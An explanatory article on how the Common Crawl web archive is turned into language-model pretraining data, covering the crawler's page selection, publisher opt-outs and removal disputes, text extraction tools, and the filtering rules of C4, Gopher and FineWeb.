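# How Common Crawl becomes language-model training data: filtering, deduplication, composition and documentation

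## What Common Crawl is and how it becomes training text

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages and one of the most widely used sources of text for training large language models. A nonprofit of the same name has maintained it since 2007 and adds roughly two billion page captures about once a month. Developers rarely train a model on the raw archive, because web pages contain code and menus, many are spam, and the same pages appear repeatedly. They first make a dataset from part of the archive by extracting the text, discarding a large share of it and deciding how often the model will see the rest.

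### What a model does with the text

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a language model as an algorithm that predicts a probable next token from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word as the model reads it. Tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, differ from model to model. The same page can therefore have different token counts, so careful researchers name the tokenizer when they report a count.

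Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of general text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is already in it. Almost any text is therefore usable, and the constraint is quantity. Stoltz and colleagues point out that most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so accurate probabilities require very large collections.

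After pretraining, developers train the model in shorter stages on particular tasks, such as answering questions. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, distinguishes pretraining, which uses documents, from this later training, which uses tasks.

In web data, a document is the text taken from one captured page. Most filters keep or drop whole documents. If Common Crawl captures the same page in ten months, the archive holds ten documents from that page, and dataset builders have to deal with the nine extras.

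*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for a recent training run by Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. The data started as 18.71 billion documents, from the web and elsewhere, totaling 25.25 trillion tokens under the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model. The average document was about 1,350 tokens, or perhaps two printed pages. Held estimates that recent models with downloadable weights train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

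### Who runs the archive, and what one release holds

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give web-scale data to researchers who could not afford their own crawler. According to its *About* page, Elbaz still chairs the board, the Elbaz Family Foundation provides most of the money, and Common Crawl has about 18 staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have each donated $250,000 since 2023. Amazon Web Services hosts the files, now more than 10 petabytes, through a sponsorship program, so anyone can download them for free. In *Q2 2026 Update*, executive director Rich Skrenta (2026) wrote that the foundation's work increasingly goes into languages that large web datasets often overlook.

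The archive grows by snapshots. A snapshot, which many papers call a dump, is one release of Common Crawl and holds the pages that the crawler fetched in one period. The snapshot for November 2026 covers 6 to 19 November. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives these figures:

| November 2026 snapshot | |
|---|---|
| Pages | 2.20 billion |
| Uncompressed size | 382.14 TiB (one TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes) |
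| Hosts (server names such as en.wikipedia.org) | 41.2 million |
| Registered domains (such as wikipedia.org) | 34.2 million |
| Addresses that no earlier crawl had visited | 767.9 million |

An average page therefore takes up about 190 kilobytes before compression. About 35% of the addresses were new to the archive, and the rest had been crawled before. The foundation advertises three to five billion new pages a month on its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, but the November count does not support that figure. A snapshot is also not a random sample of the web, because the crawler favors addresses near the center of the web's network of links.

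Each snapshot has a label made of the year and the week, such as CC-MAIN-2026-47 for November 2026. Dataset papers use these labels to identify their source snapshots.

### Raw pages and ready-made text

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in several file types, and two of them matter most for training data. WARC (Web ARChive) files hold the complete response that a web server sent, including headers and HTML. WET (WARC Encapsulated Text) files hold the plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from that HTML. WAT files hold metadata such as the links on each page. In the November snapshot, the compressed WARC files take up 87.78 TiB and the WET files 6.03 TiB, about 7% as much. A team with little storage and no extraction software of its own therefore has good reason to use the WET files.

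Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide shows Wikipedia's article on Saturn in both WARC and WET formats, from captures made on different dates. The WARC record opens with the server's technical headers, including an attempt to set a cookie, followed by more than 600,000 bytes of HTML. The WET record gives the page's title and then text from the site's menus, such as "Jump to content", "Donate" and "Recent changes". Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes WET files as the body text of pages without code or images, but the Saturn sample shows that this includes menus. A developer who starts from WET files has to remove the menu text afterwards, while one who starts from WARC files has to extract the text from scratch but can try to leave the menus out.

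Even the raw files are sometimes incomplete, because the crawler cuts off long pages to protect itself from endless streams such as internet radio. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since.

### The stages from page to training text

Developers call the full list of steps, thresholds, tools and source files that turns raw pages into a dataset its recipe. The large body of extracted text from which a recipe selects is the pool. Recipes differ a great deal in detail, but most contain the same stages, usually in this order:

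1. Crawling: Common Crawl's robot, CCBot, fetches pages and stores them.
2. Text extraction: a program separates the readable text of each page from its HTML code, menus and advertisements.
3. Rules: fixed tests, or heuristic filters, drop lines or documents that are, for instance, too short or too repetitive.
4. Language identification: a small model scores which language each document is in, and the developers keep the languages they want.
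5. Deduplication: software finds documents or passages that repeat one another, exactly or nearly, and removes the extra copies.
6. Quality scoring: another model scores each document by its likeness to chosen examples of good text, and the developers keep the high scorers or sort everything into bands.
7. Mixing: the developers decide how often training will draw on each source, topic or quality band.

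The order of these steps varies in practice. *AICC* (2025), a paper on extracting text from HTML, follows the practice of the RefinedWeb dataset. It removes exact copies first, then identifies languages and applies rules, then filters for safety with lists of banned addresses and keywords, and finally looks for near-copies. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies languages at the start, together with extraction. Marin's project overview, *The Language Modeling Pipeline*, puts quality filtering before deduplication, but in the 2026 run that Held describes, the team deduplicated first and scored afterwards.

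Some of this reordering is harmless, because a filter that tests each document on its own gives the same result whenever it runs. A set of such filters therefore keeps the same documents in any order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's Olmo 3 models, makes this point. It adds that checking for English is the slowest of the simple filters, so running it last, on only the documents that passed the faster tests, saves computing time.

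Deduplication compares documents with one another, so running it before or after filtering can change which documents survive. Suppose two sites carry nearly the same article and one site is on a list of banned addresses. If the developers deduplicate first, they may keep the copy from the banned site, which the address filter then deletes, leaving no copy of the article. If they filter addresses first, the other copy survives. How often articles are lost this way depends on the recipe, and papers seldom report it.

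### Why the archive matters, and who has refined it

Google was already training on Common Crawl text in 2019, but OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention to the archive in 2020. OpenAI started from 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data and filtered it heavily. Hall reports that the filtered text made up about 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Common Crawl's figure of more than 80% is the archive's share of the tokens OpenAI had collected. In the last stage, mixing, OpenAI sampled books and Wikipedia more often than their size alone would justify, which lowered the archive's share to about 60% without adding or removing any documents.

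A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The largest companies, in Hall's judgment, seem to have since moved to their own crawlers, while open models still get the vast majority of their pretraining data from the public archive and a few similar collections.

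Those open models depend on a fairly small family of datasets:

- CCNet (2019): Meta AI's software for splitting the archive into separate languages and removing repeats, which Meta later used for its LLaMA models.
- C4 (2019): Google's filtered version of a single snapshot, made to train its T5 models.
- Pile-CC (2020): the Common Crawl part of The Pile, a mixed collection that also included sources such as PubMed and StackExchange. The research group EleutherAI built it to train an open model on the scale of its time, as EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* recalls.
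- RefinedWeb (2023): a heavily filtered and deduplicated dataset from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, made for its Falcon models and meant to show that web text alone could beat hand-picked collections.
- RedPajama-v2 (2023): a preprocessed corpus from the company Together AI, about 30 trillion tokens according to *UltraX* (2026), which other developers can filter further.
- Dolma (2024): the corpus behind the first OLMo models of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Wolfe, in *Dolma, OLMo, and the Future of Open-Source LLMs*, singles it out because Ai2 documented the whole construction and released the tools for repeating it.
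- FineWeb (2024): a general English dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* explains the design choices one by one.
- FineWeb-Edu (2024): a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational content.
- DCLM-Baseline (2024): the reference dataset of DataComp for Language Models, a testbed in which researchers try out filtering methods on one shared pool. The University of Washington, Apple, the Toyota Research Institute and some twenty other institutions took part.
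- Nemotron-CC (2024): NVIDIA's dataset for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues, in *Nemotron-CC*, object that strict quality filters such as those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM throw away 90% of the data, and they rewrite some of the text with a language model to get more out of it.
- Dolma 3 (2025): Ai2's corpus for the Olmo 3 models, whose web text comes from 104 snapshots between mid-2013 and late 2024.
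- Atlantic-CC (December 2026): the newest of the family, from Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*. The method replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model that follows a written description of useful training text. For speed, a cascade of small models that imitate the large one did the work on the full dataset.

These datasets overlap considerably. Dolma 3 starts at CC-MAIN-2013-20, the first crawl in the WARC format, and Nemotron-CC covers 99 snapshots, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a pretraining study that reuses the dataset. A popular page can easily be in several of the twelve datasets, so anyone who combines them has to deduplicate again. When Held's team pooled 152 open datasets, most of whose volume came from a handful of large developers, it removed 2.33 billion of the 18.71 billion documents as duplicates.

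## Which pages the crawler captures

Common Crawl's choice of pages is the first filter on training text. Later steps can drop or repeat pages, but they cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched. The aims behind this choice are older than large language models.

Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reconstructed those aims from 2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, mailing-list posts and older interviews. Elbaz had left Google worried that its store of data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". The staff want the archive to serve open-ended research, so they try not to judge content. The director pointed out that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a country needs the hateful pages. Spam is the notable exception, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. The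 staff intervene by hand when that happens.

For some years the crawler worked mostly from lists of addresses that other companies donated, with the search engine startup blekko among the biggest donors. As donations dwindled, Common Crawl moved to an almost fully automatic ranking in 2017. The earliest snapshot in Dolma 3 is from 2013, so the dataset mixes pages that Common Crawl chose in quite different ways. Baack does not settle how the older selection affects models.

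### From known addresses to a snapshot

Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, CrawlDB, which held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, roughly ten times as many as one snapshot can include. According to Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the addresses come from the previous main crawl, a small side crawl just before each new main crawl, and sitemaps, the files in which sites list their own pages. An address is removed if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. The database includes only some of the addresses on large sites, because the crawler could never fetch them all.

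The ranking depends on links between sites. Common Crawl builds a graph in which each domain is a point and each link an arrow. The graph for autumn 2025 had 100.7 million domains and 6.6 billion links, according to Vaughan (2025), in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*. Every domain then receives a score called harmonic centrality, which is high when many other sites can reach it in few clicks:

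H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over every other site y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x. A site with no path to x adds zero.

In an example with four websites, a school and a football club each link to a newspaper, the newspaper links to the school, and a fan blog links to the club.

| Site | Distance from the other sites | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
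| Newspaper | school 1, club 1, blog 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| School | newspaper 1, club 2, blog 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 |
| Club | blog 1, no path from the others | 1 |
| Blog | no path from any site | 0 |

The school and the club have one incoming link each, but the school scores higher because its link comes from a site that others can reach. The blog scores zero however good its writing is. Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites, whereas harmonic centrality counts all sites equally. The crawl engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality keeps spam out better than other measures.

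Nagel (2023) told a user in *Mixture of questions* that a domain's score passes to all its pages and that its rank also sets how many of its addresses the crawler samples. The software raises the score of an address that is new or has not been visited for a while, and lowers it after a recent visit. It then skips addresses that score below a threshold, which varies with the monthly quota, and sorts the rest from highest to lowest score. Finally, according to another message in the 2022 thread, once a host or domain reaches its limit, the software skips its remaining addresses.

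These limits explain why even Wikipedia is only partly in any one snapshot. They reduce the load on servers, but Common Crawl warns on its statistics page that they also tend to leave highly ranked domains underrepresented. Common Crawl also chose the quota deliberately. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger than three billion pages would reach further into low-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

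Each crawl divides its quota between pages visited in earlier crawls and pages it has never visited. In 2023 the crawl engineer estimated that about half were repeats. Counts published since then suggest more repetition. New addresses made up about 28% of the November 2025 snapshot, by Vaughan's figures, and about 23% of the June 2026 snapshot, by the figures in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The share was higher in November 2026, at 35%. Repeat visits catch changes to a page but produce more duplicates.

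The crawler cannot store everything from the pages it chooses. The old 1 MiB cut-off on long pages applies to all the web text in Dolma 3. The archive consists almost entirely of HTML, with few PDFs. CCBot does not log in anywhere, so it cannot capture what social media sites show only to members, and Facebook has long blocked it. The crawler also runs from the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Baack counts this among the reasons most of the archive is in English.

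### Which domains return from one snapshot to the next

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) estimates how stable this selection is. All three authors work at Common Crawl. They used 51 snapshots from 2020 to 2025 and counted domains, because the crawler's limits apply at the domain level.

Their model is an urn that holds every domain the crawler might fetch. In each round the crawler draws a share c of the urn, the coverage. A share α of the urn's domains then survives to the next round, and new domains replace the rest. Two snapshots taken t rounds apart should therefore overlap by c × α^t. If c is 0.8 and α is 0.9, 72% of one snapshot's domains would reappear in the next snapshot, and 47% would appear in the snapshot five rounds later. The values of c and α also determine how fast the total number of distinct domains grows as snapshots accumulate. In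 this example, about 12% of the domains in each new snapshot would eventually be absent from all earlier snapshots.

The team could thus estimate c and α separately from the overlaps and from the growth. The overlaps implied longer-lived domains than the growth did, so a single urn of interchangeable domains does not describe the archive. The fit improved a good deal when the team split the urn into a core, whose domains never vanish and appear in every snapshot, and a remainder that comes and goes. Both kinds of evidence then put the core at about 40% of the urn. Coverage was about 0.78. If that value holds for the domains outside the core, the core supplies about 46% of the domains in any one snapshot.

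The 40% is not a share of the web, because the urn contains only domains that Common Crawl's rules make eligible. A core domain may also contribute different pages each month. When the team fitted the model to pages instead of domains, using the German Academic Web, a twice-yearly crawl that starts from about 150 academic homepages, the core was only about 6%. That archive works differently and covers other sites, so its figure does not carry over to Common Crawl, but it is a reason not to take 40% as a share of pages.

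Combining many Common Crawl snapshots still favors the core sites that the crawler captures every time. Each snapshot gives them another chance to contribute text, while a short-lived site gets a few chances at most.

### Central sites and useful text

A site's position in the link graph is a poor guide to the value of its text for training. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, another paper from Common Crawl, Ostendorff (2026) extracted 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts from 224 randomly chosen WARC files, about 0.25% of a snapshot from early 2024. Ostendorff scored the documents with ten classifiers, including those of DCLM and Nemotron-CC and a faster imitation of FineWeb-Edu's. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, so pages on the same host tend to score alike.

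Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of these pages:

| Order in which the crawler takes hosts | High-scoring pages, relative to random order |
|---|---|
| By harmonic centrality | 0.7 to 1.8 times, depending on the classifier |
| By each host's true share of high-scoring pages | 4.0 to 8.0 times |

The centrality order also reached only 223 top-level domains (endings such as .de or .uk), while the random order reached 422. Language is part of the explanation. DCLM's classifier was trained on English examples, yet it scores the typical non-English host far higher than the typical English one. Its scores fall slightly as centrality rises across all hosts, but rise slightly among English hosts alone.

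An alternative is to fetch three pages from each host, score them, and crawl deeply only the hosts whose samples score well. In simulation, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth when the budget was small. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew.

For the real crawl, Ostendorff compared the share of each host's known addresses that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of the fetched pages that GneissWeb, a strict filter from IBM, would keep. Across 5.65 million hosts, the rank correlation was −0.08, or practically none. By this estimate, the snapshot left out 58 million pages that GneissWeb would have kept, even though Common Crawl already had their addresses. About 62% of these pages are on 369,534 hosts, or 6.5% of the hosts compared. News publishers and scholarly repositories are prominent among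 these hosts, and sites ending in .uk account for 23% of the missed pages.

The 58 million figure depends on the assumption that unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones from the same host. The simulations replay pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and Ostendorff trained no models on the results. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) did train models in *Craw4LLM*, using a graph of 900 million pages from a commercial search engine's index. Their crawler ranked pages by predicted value for pretraining and matched the model performance of earlier crawls with 21% of the addresses. Ostendorff reports that, in the same study, crawling the most-linked pages first reached 69.5% of the best attainable performance, compared with 78.1% for random order.

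This does not mean Common Crawl should adopt such a ranking. Ostendorff regards the mismatch as expected in an archive built for many uses, and warns that a crawler guided by classifier scores may collect less from languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly. That loss would be harder to repair than a bad filter, because developers can rerun a filter on the raw archive. Low-scoring sites can also link to good ones, a benefit the simulations did not count.

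### Site owners who keep the crawler out

A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell each bot which parts of the site it may visit. Compliance is voluntary, as Deck (2026) notes in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, and some AI companies have evaded the file with disguised crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself by name and follows robots.txt, according to Skrenta (2025) in *Setting the Record Straight*, so a site can block it with an entry in that file.

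The latest count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), checked 10,000 of the most popular websites on 25 November. Of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt it could read, 17.8% blocked CCBot, the highest share for any of the 14 AI bots in the survey. AnswerIndex originally published 26.1% because it counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as blocking every bot. Under the internet standard, a crawler may treat denied access as no restriction.

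The true share of popular sites closed to CCBot is probably above 17.8%, because a survey of robots.txt files misses other ways of blocking it. Many sites deliver their pages through a content delivery network, a company whose servers sit between the site and its visitors and can block bots. Cloudflare, one of the largest, introduced a feature for blocking AI crawlers in June 2024. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* (2025) reports that Cloudflare added a service in July 2025 that lets owners charge crawlers, including CCBot. Mohanadasan (2026) points out in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* that the network may block CCBot without the owner's knowledge.

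News publishers have gone furthest in blocking crawlers. Baack names the New York Times among the sites that block Common Crawl. Since May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, has blocked every bot not on its approved list. Such blanket blocking is still uncommon. Deck cites an analysis of 1,000 leading English-language publishers in which about 2% did this.

Publishers can also write to Common Crawl's lawyers. Since September 2025 the foundation has published every legal request it has received in an Opt-Out Registry, partly because many users of the archive did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes the BBC, The Guardian and the Associated Press, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news sites (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

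### Paywalled articles and removal requests

In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive held millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. According to PPC Land, many news sites send the full article and then check for a subscription with code that runs in the reader's browser. CCBot never runs that code, so it stores the whole text. Skrenta replied the same day that CCBot does not log in, go "behind paywalls" or use any method to evade restrictions. Both accounts of what the software does can be accurate, because a crawler that only saves what servers send will still collect articles that publishers meant to sell. The dispute is over whether to call that going behind a paywall.

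Reisner's reporting on removals was more damaging. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the newspaper said that November that the foundation had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, was told in December 2024 that about half of its members' content had been removed. Reisner found many articles from the Times and the alliance's members still in the archive, and the storage logs showed no change to any content file since 2016. Yet Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every snapshot from 2013 through 2022, and similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains.

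Skrenta denied lying to publishers. He said the foundation cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking them, so it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. By his account, "no captures" means that the search index shows no pages, though the files may still contain them. He did not explain where the figure of one half came from. His reply confirms Reisner's central finding about training data, that the old files are unchanged and anyone who downloads them also gets the articles.

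In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance objected in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that the opt-out list covers only future crawling and that some members had asked for removals more than two and a half years earlier without success. CNN, NBC and USA Today were among the 20 publishers behind the letter, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter arguing that copyright does not oblige owners to opt out. Skrenta declined to comment to Tobitt on that letter, but said the foundation was helping to develop a common standard for websites to state whether AI developers may use their pages.

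## Extracting text and removing pages by fixed rules

Developers either use Common Crawl's WET text or extract their own from the raw HTML. They then apply fixed rules that remove much of this text. In Ai2's recipe for Dolma 3, the rules and a check for English together removed more than five in six documents.

### From HTML to text

C4, RedPajama and Dolma all start from the WET files, menus included. Developers who start from the WARC files mostly choose among three open-source tools:

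- jusText scores each paragraph by its density of stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "of" that hold sentences together. Menus and lists of links contain few of them. EleutherAI used jusText for Pile-CC. By default it can also discard paragraphs that are not in English.
- trafilatura isolates the main content of a page and leaves out menus, headers, footers and advertisements. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use it.
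- resiliparse is built for speed and for badly formed HTML. DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 use it. The appendix of *Olmo 3* describes the input as WET files, but those contain no HTML to parse, so the main text, which has WARC files, must be right.

Atlantic-CC uses a language model instead.

Three teams have tested extraction methods by training small models on the text each method produced. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, using text filtered only for English. The models trained on trafilatura's output clearly beat those trained on WET text.

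The other two teams published scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, applied RefinedWeb's rules to each version of the text and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. The DCLM scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy, so they can't be compared with the scores in the Blu-WERP column.

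| Text source | DCLM, 22 core tasks | DCLM, all 53 tasks | Blu-WERP, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 | 40.57 |
| jusText | not tested | not tested | 44.74 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 | 44.29 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 | 44.02 |

WET text comes last in every column, usually by a wide margin. The three extractors are within a point of one another, and trafilatura and resiliparse rank in opposite order in the two DCLM columns. Li and colleagues therefore chose resiliparse for its speed, since it runs eight times as fast as trafilatura and the pool holds 240 trillion tokens. They also suggest that WET text could partly explain why models trained on C4, RedPajama and Dolma scored below models trained on RefinedWeb.

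Gowtham and colleagues also found that their later filters kept 50% of the tokens extracted with jusText, 43% with trafilatura and 19% with resiliparse. These shares do not show which tool yields the most text, because jusText discards many poor paragraphs during extraction and leaves less for the filters to remove.

Extraction can also damage the text it keeps, including mathematical notation. For its math pages, the Olmo team used FineMath, a separate dataset in which the pages had been processed again to preserve the formulas.

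### C4's rules

Google's team found that most of the WET text in C4's source snapshot, from April 2019, was not natural language. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the rules that reduced it to about 750 gigabytes. Three of them act on lines. A line survives only if

- it ends in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark,
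- it has at least three words, and
- it does not contain the word "Javascript", which usually signals a warning to switch JavaScript on.

The other rules removed entire pages if they had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket ({), or any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The bracket rule was meant to catch stray code.

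The punctuation rule makes most sense as a way to clean WET text. Menu items, buttons and headings rarely end in a period, so the rule deletes them without analyzing the HTML. It also deletes captions, list items, verse and prose written without final periods.

The word list is the bluntest of C4's rules. A single match anywhere removes the whole page, regardless of the page's length or what the word means in context. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) mistakenly lists it as a rule that removes lines. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* warns that word rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages.

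*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) accompanied the release of C4 in three versions: fully filtered, filtered without the word list, and filtered only for English. Comparing the first two versions shows which pages the word list removes and whose writing they contain.

### Gopher's rules

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind filtered MassiveWeb, the web portion of the training data for its Gopher model. Its rules drop whole documents with abnormal statistics rather than editing lines. To remove explicit pages, DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch filter instead of a word list.

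| What the rule measures | A document stays only if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | it is 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs (#) and ellipses | there is at most one of either per ten words |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | they are at most 90% of lines |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | they are at most 30% of lines |
| Words with at least one letter | they are at least 80% of words |
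| Common words | it has at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Duplicate lines, and separately duplicate paragraphs | they are at most 30% of the total and hold at most 20% of characters |
| The most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | it holds at most 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
| All repeated phrases of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | they hold at most 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11% or 10% of characters |

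The common-word rule catches pages that pass as English but contain no coherent English. The repetition rules address language models' known tendency to repeat themselves, which may come partly from repetition in their training text. The limits tighten as the phrases get longer, because a repeated ten-word passage is much less likely to be an accident than a repeated pair of words.

DeepMind considered using a language model to rank documents by the probability the model assigned them, but decided against it. Repetitive text scores well because it is predictable, and the scoring takes a lot of computation and may introduce bias. The team also worried that classifiers trained on approved sources such as Wikipedia could filter out dialects and styles of writing. The RefinedWeb team gave a similar reason for using trained filters only to identify languages.

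Two experiments suggest that the rules help. DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes of text from each stage of its recipe, and the rules sharply improved the models' predictions on news summaries and book passages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering raised average accuracy on six tasks from 52.7% to 54.3% for a model with one billion parameters, and from 57.4% to 58.2% for one with three billion. This filtering combined Gopher's rules with others that delete lines such as "3 likes" or a navigation button, and that drop a document if the deletions remove more than 5% of it.

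The RefinedWeb team found that these gains did not carry over to every dataset. When it applied the rules to The Pile, it had to loosen some limits because they were deleting books and code.

Gopher's limits have nevertheless become a standard. RefinedWeb and FineWeb adopted them, DCLM took its rules from RefinedWeb, and the Olmo team followed DCLM. The *FLUX* recipe (March 2026) keeps Gopher's numbers for length, symbols and common words, and adds a much stricter requirement that stop words make up at least 20% of a document.

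Both rule sets assume English. Many languages do not use English punctuation, so *mT5* (2020) replaced C4's line rule with one that requires each page to have at least three lines of 200 characters or more. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps Gopher's minimum of two common words but builds each language's list from the most frequent words in reference texts.

### Two invented pages

The following forum post, written as a single line, shows how differently the two sets treat the same text:

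> The chain on my bike slips when I climb. I changed the cassette last month but kept the old chain. Could that be the problem? The shop wants 60 euros to look at it.

The second text is a product page of eight lines, with slashes for the line breaks:

> Trailhead steel water bottle with bamboo lid / In stock and ready to ship from our warehouse / This bottle keeps drinks cold for a full day. / Fits most bike cages, car cup holders and backpack pockets / Wash by hand and dry with the lid off / Free returns within 30 days / Customers who bought this also looked at our lunch boxes / Add to cart

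| Test | Forum post | Product page |
|---|---|---|
| C4: lines that end in punctuation | 1 of 1 | 1 of 8 |
| C4: sentences left (at least 5) | 5 | 1 |
| **Result under C4's rules** | **kept** | **dropped** |
| Gopher: words (at least 50) | 35 | 62 |
| Gopher: mean word length (3 to 10) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Gopher: words with a letter (at least 80%) | 97% | 98% |
| Gopher: common words from the list (at least 2) | 4 | 4 |
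| **Result under Gopher's rules** | **dropped** | **kept** |

Length is the only reason Gopher's rules drop the post. C4's rules keep it because its single line ends in a period; otherwise they would remove that line and nothing would be left. Gopher's rules keep the product page even though it has hardly any sentences, because its vocabulary and word lengths are ordinary and it has no repeated text.

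A recipe that combines the two sets of rules can lose both pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mostly of machine-generated text, reports that Dolma combines them, dropping a document if more than half of its lines lack final punctuation or if the original text fails Gopher's tests. *DeGenTWeb* loosened this for its own work by deleting the unpunctuated lines first and running Gopher's tests on the rest, because footers and similar clutter were making valid pages fail.

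### Blocking pages by address

Developers can also reject a page by its address before processing its text. The RefinedWeb team combined several blocklists into one of 4.6 million domains, aimed at fraudulent and adult sites. It also scored each address by the words in it, giving more serious words heavier weights. The team found that common blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

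Such lists were often made for other purposes. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduced a version of the multilingual OSCAR dataset, uses one called UT1. Schools normally use this list to control internet access, so a training dataset built with it reflects a judgment about what pupils should see. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and people and automated tools both add to it.

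RefinedWeb also blocks Wikipedia, arXiv and other sources of good text, because the team expected users to add clean copies separately. Anyone who trains on RefinedWeb alone therefore gets little text from these sources.

FineWeb relies on a URL blocklist to remove adult content, but according to its documentation, a significant number of toxic documents remain. In Dolma 3, banned words in URLs account for only 0.9% of the documents.

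### What each rule removes, and whether it helps

Penedo and colleagues applied an address blocklist, an English check and Gopher's rules to C4's own source snapshot, removed near-copies, and then measured C4's rules separately. The rules they list do not include the word list. They then developed their own rules by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse sample of one old snapshot. They set limits where pages from the worse sample were more common, trained models to test 16 candidate rules, and kept three.

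| Rule | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| C4: delete lines without final punctuation | about 30% |
| C4: minimum lengths | 4.3% |
| C4: no curly brackets | 2.8% |
| C4: "lorem ipsum", "Javascript" and cookie or terms-of-use notices | under 0.5% each |
| All the C4 rules above except final punctuation | about 7% |
| FineWeb: drop a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
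| FineWeb: drop a document if duplicated lines hold too many of its characters | 12.47% |
| FineWeb: drop a document if at least 67% of its lines are under 30 characters | 3.73% |
| The three FineWeb rules together | about 22% |

The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The other rules together gave a larger gain and removed far fewer tokens, so the team left the punctuation rule out of FineWeb. FineWeb instead uses a milder rule based on the share of lines in the whole document that end with punctuation. The invented product page would just pass this rule, with one punctuated line in eight, or 12.5%. One more line without end punctuation would lower the share to 11%, and the page would be deleted.

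FineWeb's three rules together raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The evidence for each exact limit is weaker. The 16 candidates scored between 42.03% and 42.93%, and the three chosen scored between 42.65% and 42.85%. With two models trained for each candidate, differences that small could easily be noise.

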